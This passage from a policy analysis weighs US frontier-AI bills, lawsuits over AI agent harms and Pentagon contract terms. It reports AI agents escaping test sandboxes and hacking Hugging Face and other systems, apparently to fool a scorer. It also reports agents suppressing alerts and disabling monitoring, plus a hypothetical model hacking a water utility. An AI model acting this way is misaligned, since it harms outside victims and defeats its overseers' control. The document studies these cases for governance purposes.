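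In September, a senior executive at OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would bind most tightly, endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is only modest evidence that the duties were well judged, because large developers can afford audits more easily than smaller competitors can, and the July version of the bill would also have spared them a patchwork of state rules. But the endorsement does make it harder to argue that the duties were unworkable.

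House leaders did not take up the bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### What H.R. 9925 would require

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. It sorts developers into three tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

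- Any company that trains a frontier model has to publish a report on its capabilities, restrictions and risks, before or when it deploys the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit of whether it has done so. It must also report catastrophic risks from its models, including models in internal use.
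- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses, which may see unredacted records at any time.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verification organizations.

The bill's most important definition is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Medicare breach would have fallen far below this threshold, and the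 attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met it either. Both would still have had to be reported if they counted as a "loss of control", which the bill lists separately as a critical safety incident.

The bill lets the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency. If a verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who can then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court in Washington. Order 14409 includes none of these protections, and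 Anthropic had nothing like them in June.

But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary could not show a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, other officials could not use a different law for the same purpose. This would give developers considerable certainty but reduce the government's flexibility. Whether that reduction is a benefit or a loss depends on one's view of the June directive.

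The ordinary penalty, up to $1 million a day, looks rather small. A month-long violation would cost at most $30 million, or 0.6 percent of the $5 billion in revenue at which a developer counts as very large. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

### The three proposals of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new text, although Trahan says the two are still talking. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, and the other two proposals wouldn't either.

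Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on 3 December. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and dangerous AI development. The SAFE AI Act is at the earliest stage of the legislative process. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that they were still consulting experts and working with the relevant committees.

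The table compares the three bills, mainly as Hashim and colleagues describe them. Entries marked "July" come from H.R. 9925, and the revised FRONTIER text may differ on those points. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision, though the bill may still have one.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
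| Models covered | Frontier models | Advanced AI models | July: models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| When | Before internal use and before release | Before release | July: continuing assessment, with no set test before release |
| Binding safety standards | Yes, set by the government | Government approval for each model | None at federal level |
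| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval | Yes. July: 45-day and 90-day emergency orders |
| Penalties | Civil penalties | – | July: up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Liability | Developer answers for a model's unintended actions against third parties | – | – |
| Start | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months | – | July: main rules due within 180 days |

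MONITOR is a full licensing law because it would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Whether they are right depends on how voluntary the current arrangement really is.

FRONTIER gives the developer much more discretion. In the July version, the company writes its own safety framework, subject to minimum requirements, and the verification organization judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill sets no fixed threshold for this judgment, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

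Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the most demanding of the three, with good reason. It is the only one that would put government staff inside the companies, and it would require tests before a developer uses a model internally. The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of internal testing, so a check only before release would have come too late to prevent it. Even SAFE might not have helped, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation at the time. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, and a badly isolated test is itself dangerous.

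If prevention fails, SAFE's liability clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning people or organizations outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious example. The lack of human intent makes that attack hard to prosecute, but it would also make the developer liable under the clause. The clause fits less well when a customer deliberately directs an agent to attack someone, because the customer intended the attack. The victim might then need a different ground for suing the developer.

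### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE also contains a power that no earlier bill had, according to Hashim and colleagues. The power is meant for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do the same research faster. If AI systems begin improving themselves this way, a model could become far more capable between evaluations. Evaluators would then learn little from testing a finished model about what its successor might do a few weeks later.

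The draft would let CAISI require developers to state limits in advance and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. It could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

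Each kind of limit has its own difficulty. Regulators' concern is growth in capabilities, but they would need a scale to measure it. If Heron solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks in January and its successor solves 80 percent in March, the score has doubled, but whether the danger has doubled depends on which tasks the successor learned to do. Computing power is easier to measure, but a better training method can produce a stronger model with the same amount. Human oversight is harder still to measure, because an engineer who formally approves a thousand changes a day can't meaningfully review them.

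CAISI's power to impose limits under the draft is also optional, so an administration that admires the industry's "self-policing" could leave it unused. Even so, the clause addresses a problem that release testing can't solve, and a later administration could use the power without going back to Congress.

A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors, and how quickly that ability is growing. It would give officials no power to slow this progress. The two proposals complement each other, because officials can't sensibly limit a rate of progress they can't measure.

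SAFE's main weakness is its start date. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the duties would begin 18 months after the bill became law. There is a case for some delay, because the government has to write standards and hire evaluators who understand frontier models, and developers have to know the rules before they can follow them. But 18 months is a long time in this field. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, Congress would have had little reason to think about a model like Mythos, because Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until ten months later. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have given the government only 90 days to set up a testing programme.

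### Heron under the three proposals

Larkfield finished training Heron on 11 January 2027 and began using it internally that day. Suppose first that each proposal is law and fully in force. Suppose too that Larkfield has $400 million in revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years, and that the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the tiers and time limits from July.

Under the voluntary scheme, Larkfield used Heron internally for 49 days, starting on 11 January. SAFE would have prohibited this until government evaluators had tested Heron. MONITOR would have allowed it, because its licence applies to release, not internal use. FRONTIER would also have allowed it, but Larkfield would have needed a published framework that covered internal use and would have had to report any catastrophic risk discovered.

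In the original story, testers discovered on 15 March that Heron could break into the software of water utilities. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have had a chance to find this before Larkfield used Heron at all. Under MONITOR, a verification organization would look for such problems before the release. Under FRONTIER, the discovery might depend on Larkfield's own staff. Larkfield is a large developer but falls below the very large tier, so it does not have to retain a verification organization. The bill's yearly audit checks whether Larkfield has followed its own framework, and an auditor could confirm this without learning what Heron can do to a water utility.

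All three proposals let officials do more than ask for a fix once they know of a problem. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could block the release, and under MONITOR, the government could withhold approval. It is unclear whether handing Heron to trusted partners on 31 March counts as a release under MONITOR. If it does not, the model could reach dozens of companies before the government approves it.

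Under FRONTIER, the secretary would have to show that Heron posed an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An attack on a city's water supply might well cause that much harm. A provisional order issued on 15 March would run until 29 April. A final order issued on 29 April would run until 28 July, well past the planned public release on 12 May. Larkfield would get a hearing, and the order would have to state what Larkfield must do to have it lifted.

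Suppose instead that in February Heron breaks into a water company's billing system without instructions, and the company spends $2 million on repairs. Under FRONTIER, Larkfield would probably have to report this as a loss of control, but the damage is far too small for an emergency order. SAFE would let the water company seek the $2 million from Larkfield. Most accidents will probably be closer in scale to this one than to the poisoned city, which is a good reason to take the liability clause seriously.

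Even if SAFE had become law on 1 January 2027, most of its duties would not begin until 1 July 2028, more than 13 months after Heron's public release. Throughout Heron's timeline, the government would have only the emergency power.

### Other bills, and Anthropic's draft

The Senate has had a stricter testing bill since 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), proposed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce until the system met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests, which would include red-teaming and third-party evaluations, and would examine a system's training data and weights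 (the numbers a model learns in training).

The bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), presents the programme as a way to give Congress evidence for later decisions. Unusually, the bill would also impose a strict bar on deployment while the government was still finding out what the rules should be. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, whereas H.R. 9925 would cap the penalty for an ordinary violation at $1 million. LegisLetter lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

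Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has her own framework. Separate bills from June and July 2026 address incident reporting and emergency shutdown.

Anthropic also wrote a bill, and in October *Politico* published a draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that it would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Those thresholds are nearly the same as FRONTIER's.

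Safety advocates were still angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft.

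Almost everyone in this dispute wanted a statute, but they disagreed about whether a particular statute would expand or limit the government's power. The same question applies to the clause in H.R. 9925 that makes emergency orders the only route. Companies that fear another sudden directive have good reason to want a high threshold and a single procedure, while legislators worried about a danger that nobody has yet described have good reason to reject both.

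### Practical objections

Supporters of voluntary access press hardest on the objection that mandatory evaluation causes delay. Maloy answers that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. This is fair as a principle, but it leaves open how long the evaluation may take. It matters more what happens when the regulator does nothing. MONITOR blocks a release until the regulator acts, so the worry about slow officials applies in full. Under H.R. 9925, the release goes ahead unless the regulator intervenes, and even an emergency order expires unless the secretary acts again. A bill can therefore require evaluation without letting officials block a release through inaction, but a dangerous model then gets released if they are slow or short of staff.

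The sponsors have responded more directly to concerns about small developers. In a July statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of H.R. 9925, said that the bill dealt only with "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared startups by tying coverage to spending on research and development. The bill's tiers largely support his description. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model, without training it much further, has no obligations under the bill, and a small company that trains its own frontier model mainly has to publish a report and disclose incidents.

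Spending, like the model size in Biden's 2023 order, becomes a poor guide to danger as training gets cheaper. H.R. 9925 lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without one, the Under Secretary could exempt more companies over time, but only Congress could extend the requirements to smaller companies whose models developed dangerous abilities. Jacobs at least recognizes the problem, describing SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

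Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. H.R. 9925 defines a frontier model by computing power, so open-weight models can qualify. But an emergency order works by requiring a developer to stop, and a developer can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. Testing before release therefore matters much more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's servers. SAFE and MONITOR are better designed for this than FRONTIER, which lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the weights.

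Under H.R. 9925, a small company that downloads a model and trains it a modest amount further could become the developer of a frontier model, because the bill adds the original training to any later substantial modification. Much would depend on what counts as "substantial", which the Under Secretary must define by rule within 180 days.

Foreign rivals are the hardest case. The July release from Obernolte's office includes a promise to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". That is plausible for FRONTIER, since most of its duties do not delay a model's release. It is less plausible for a licensing law, and least plausible for SAFE's limits on growth, which are meant to slow it. The bills would reach some foreign developers. H.R. 9925 applies to developers in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sold a frontier model to American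 customers would have to comply. But American fines could not reach a laboratory that stayed in China and published its model's weights.

Supporters can reply that the possibility of a Chinese accident does not make an American one less dangerous, and that this summer's incidents involved an American company. This is a good argument for testing and reporting, which take little time for what they reveal. It is a weaker argument for growth limits, because *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort, and a limit that binds only American developers would meet only part of that request.

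### After 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. These will include H.R. 9925, S. 2938 and the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced a month before that date. To revive a bill, a sponsor has to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and starts again in committee. If SAFE is still a discussion draft, there is no bill to lapse, and its sponsors could introduce it for the first time in January.

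The loss is limited because neither chamber has passed any of these bills, and the sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the first day of the next Congress. They will have to gather cosponsors again, which matters most for the FRONTIER Act. It had three Republican sponsors in July, but the one who introduced it no longer formally supports it in its revised form.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. All but one of the lead sponsors of the three December proposals are Democrats, so their bills should be much easier to get started. The compromise behind the June draft also looks out of date. Obernolte needed a Democrat to sponsor his bill, and Democrats had to accept a limit on state laws to get his cooperation. A Democratic majority can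 write its own bill without that limit, as the revised FRONTIER Act already does.

Any such bill would be hard to pass. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes, probably many of them, and only SAFE, of the three bills, currently has a Republican sponsor.

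Republicans have shown some interest. Hawley has backed mandatory testing since 2025. In a *Transformer* series published in the first week of December, Representative Nathaniel Moran urged fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that would still let the country move fast. A poll in the same series found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. None of this commits anyone to a licensing law or a government evaluator in every laboratory, so a narrower bill on reporting and audits, close to what OpenAI endorsed in September, is the most likely to attract enough votes.

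Even if Congress passed SAFE and Trump signed it on 1 August 2027, which would be quick, most of its duties would not begin until 1 February 2029, under the next president. Until then, only its emergency power would be in force, and Trump's commerce secretary would hold it.

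## The case for holding developers to account in court

Courts can already hear claims that a company endangered the public, using laws that predate AI, whereas most of the duties in the SAFE AI Act are unlikely to begin before 2029. By November 2026, several plaintiffs had sued rather than wait for Congress. JB Branch, who directs AI governance policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that the companies fight regulation "tooth and nail" and then cry for help when the dangers arrive.

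A plaintiff can ask for damages, which compensate for harm already done, or an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages have support in both parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that Republican and Democratic senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Liability fits the views of an administration that dislikes licensing, because developers still decide what to release and pay only if something goes wrong.

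Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, could isolate its test systems properly for $5 million a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The work would spare outsiders an average of $8 million a year in losses. Larkfield has a financial reason to do it if the victims can sue, but otherwise the company saves $5 million a year by leaving them exposed.

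This reasoning fails for the worst accidents. A company with $400 million in revenue can't pay a $20 billion claim, and once it is bankrupt, further harm costs it nothing. Insurers would normally cover part of such a claim, but Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Damages are therefore a reasonable remedy for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but not for the disasters that worry people most. Preventing those through the courts requires an injunction.

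### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of state law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, and has long been used against people who block highways or pollute rivers.

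Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI took the safeguards off models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

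The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure, closely monitored sandboxes (isolated test environments). Bonta alleges that the company was breaking its own internal policies at the time. This is the most conventional part of the case because a judge can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records without deciding how safe an AI model should be.

Bonta alleges harm well beyond Hugging Face. He lists intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his view, anyone who relies on a connected computer now shares the burden of guarding against OpenAI's experiments.

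Bonta wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

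The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts losses of control, eighty of them would cost each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, $200,000. It could instead count deceptive statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

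OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence, because courts don't treat common practice as proof of adequate care. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. The repairs matter more, because an injunction governs future conduct and a judge may see little point in ordering OpenAI to do what it has already done. According to Boone, Bonta responds that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November the company published research finding that models become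 harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

Under California law, OpenAI has 30 days to respond from the date it formally received the complaint. The earliest deadline would be 16 December 2026, and the parties can agree to extend it. OpenAI may well begin with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the claims fail in law even if every alleged fact is true. California courts normally hold a first scheduling conference within 180 days of filing, which here means by mid-May 2027.

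### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court for much more. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the four nonprofits want the judge to bar these companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

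The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law because it is unusually broad. A business practice that violates almost any other law also violates this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI improve itself recursively
- building AI that equals human intelligence, or superintelligence that far exceeds it
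- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

Hacking is illegal when a person does it, but no statute forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need another legal basis for most of the items on the list. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

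Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg, more mildly, mentioned "many important concerns". The complaint also includes the insurance warning from Anthropic's stock market filing.

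These statements are useful in court because a party's own words are usually admissible against it, and a company whose chief executive predicted a danger will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But a forecast is poor evidence that a particular model will cause a particular harm. Altman made his remark before OpenAI had built anything dangerous, and Amodei's 25 percent estimate is about the future of AI in general, including what other companies and governments do with it.

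Using candid warnings as evidence also has a drawback. If executives expect plaintiffs to quote every warning back at them, their lawyers will advise them to give fewer. The nonprofits can reply that a company that believes its own warnings should act on them. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes them as writing that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

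### Who may sue, and over what harm

Bonta should easily be able to establish standing, the right to bring a particular claim. In a separate complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General cited the office's statutory power to seek an injunction against anyone who engages "or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The state does not have to show that it lost anything.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing over an unfair business practice in California have had to show that it cost them money or property. A risk of human extinction does not meet this test, because it threatens the nonprofits no more than anyone else and has not yet cost them anything. The nonprofits' best precedent is probably *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that an organization can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its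 existing mission. Spending on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. If Heat Initiative had to divert staff to deal with the effects of AI systems, for example, it might qualify. The companies will probably answer that campaigning against dangerous technology is these groups' normal work.

Causation is also easier for Bonta to prove. The agents left OpenAI's test systems and broke into Hugging Face, with no outsider's decision in between. For the deception claim, he only needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, even if nobody acted on them.

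The nonprofits can also cite real incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs describe agents trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassing a paywall to access Georgia's vote counts. But the incidents in their opening pages involve OpenAI or Anthropic models, so they may have to rely more on harm that hasn't happened yet in their case against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

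California precedent gives plaintiffs some hope. In 2017 an appeals court there held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because, decades earlier, they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. A California judge need not follow Oklahoma, but an injunction against a model that nobody has built would go considerably further than the lead paint ruling, which concerned paint already on the walls.

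### When nobody told the agent to do it

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so this rule does not straightforwardly apply. Bonta avoids the problem by suing over what OpenAI's staff did. He alleges that they chose to run dangerous models, removed the safeguards and failed to watch closely enough. On this theory, careless testing caused the attack, much as careless welding might cause a fire.

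A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

OpenAI will probably focus on foreseeability. It could argue that nobody expected its agents to work together, let alone attack another company to fool a scoring program. Bonta replies that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm and don't require it to have predicted every step. Bonta's argument is stronger, since OpenAI was testing these agents specifically for their hacking skill.

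### An order that a judge could enforce

A judge who rules against a developer must write an order clear enough for the company to understand and the court to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to keep a "reasonable" data security program, because the order gave no clear standard for judging compliance. An order telling OpenAI to test its models safely would have the same defect. A better order would list specific measures, such as cutting test systems off from the public internet, keeping someone on duty who can stop a run, and notifying outside victims within a day. Courts can appoint an independent expert to check whether the company complies.

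The nonprofits' order is much harder to draft. If the judge forbade Larkfield to develop anything "more capable" than Heron, it would be unclear whether the ban covered a successor that scored the same on hacking but better on chemistry, or one that did the same work at a tenth of the cost. Even a repair that made Heron follow instructions more reliably could count as a new capability. The judge, who has no technical staff, would have to choose the tests, set the limits and revise both as the technology changed.

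California courts can refuse such work. In 2007 an appeals court declined to let patients use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce staffing levels in nursing homes, because the trial judge would have had to take over an agency's job and oversee a burdensome injunction. The AI companies could cite that case. The nonprofits could answer that the nursing homes already had a regulator, whereas Swenson notes that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI. That answer is reasonable but may not be enough, because judges who see that Congress is considering several bills may conclude that elected officials should decide whether to freeze an entire industry.

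Lawsuits can change what a company does before any judge rules. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and asked the court to find that the way OpenAI sells the chatbot is a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion that was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it would resume only with more safeguards. The company may have had other reasons for the pause, but the timing suggests that a plausible threat of an injunction can influence what a developer does.

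AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A company has a much stronger defense against such a claim if a judge or statute requires it to slow down than if it agreed to do so with its competitors.

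### The CLAIM Act and the Senate bill

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, who also leads the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that the suits would be for damages.

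Third parties need the help because they have no contract with the developer. One example is the water company whose billing system Heron broke into, at a cost of $2 million. The federal computer crime law lets victims sue, but generally only over intentional access, and nobody at Larkfield intended any. A negligence claim would also be difficult because California often denies compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's supreme court rejected such claims from businesses that lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The water company could argue that the intrusion damaged its property, and it might win, but legal fees could use up much of the $2 million. A clear rule making developers liable to third parties for what their agents do would make the claim far cheaper to bring. SAFE's liability clause has the same aim.

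The CLAIM Act would do little to help either suit filed in November. Bonta already has statutory authority to sue, and the nonprofits want to prevent future harm, which a right to damages doesn't address. The act would mainly help companies like Hugging Face.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, goes further. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Including operators makes sense, because a customer who gives an agent careless instructions may be more to blame than the company that trained it. Criminal liability is harder to justify for an accident, and much would depend on what prosecutors had to prove about a defendant's state of mind. The bill also faces the 3 January deadline.

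### What a lawsuit can bring to light

Litigation is slow, but it can force companies to disclose facts they would prefer to keep private. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question employees under oath. A judge can punish a company that refuses. The threat of a suit also helps preserve evidence. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

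Bonta's investigation shows why a state might want a judge's help. He had already sent OpenAI subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), and by his account the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The disputed exchange still produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. A judge can order disclosure over OpenAI's objections, whereas METR's inquiry in August depended on the company's permission.

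A regulator with legal powers could get some of the same information earlier. The table compares the two for Heron.

| What someone wants to know | A lawsuit after an accident | A regulator that can demand answers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Can Heron break into water utilities? | Test records, if Larkfield ran the tests and kept the results | Its own tests, before release |
| Did engineers warn their managers? | Emails and sworn testimony | Internal records, if the law covers them, or a whistleblower |
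| How often has Heron escaped control? | Incident logs that the judge considers relevant | A report of each incident soon after it happens |
| Do competing models have the same fault? | Little, unless the plaintiff sues those companies too | Comparable tests or reports from every covered company |
| What does the public learn? | Evidence from an open trial, but often little after a settlement | Whatever the law requires the agency to publish |

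Lawsuits are better at establishing who knew about a danger and why they went ahead, but regulators are better placed to find it in time to fix it. The two can work together, since a company's reports to a regulator may become evidence in a later suit. In September, Senate negotiators considered combining them in a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, which gives courts a standard to apply, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

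Without a regulator, plaintiffs who want to prevent a disaster will have difficulty getting a court to act in time. California's lead paint litigation began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019, which is longer than any AI model will stay at the frontier. A court can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, but the plaintiff has to show early on that the case is likely to succeed. Much of the evidence for that is in the developer's files, which the plaintiff may not see until discovery.

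## Whether the military should get models without supplier limits

A supplier can prohibit a use of its model by contract, before any harm occurs and without waiting for a judge. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop either limit, which led to the supply-chain-risk designation. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the dispute as being over terms the two sides had already agreed on.

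Both sides say they oppose unlawful surveillance and weapons that nobody controls. They disagree about whether a company may add its own limits to the legal ones, and about how much the law already forbids.

### The "any lawful use" policy and the classified networks

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). Hegseth gave an under secretary 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that, under this language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

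According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

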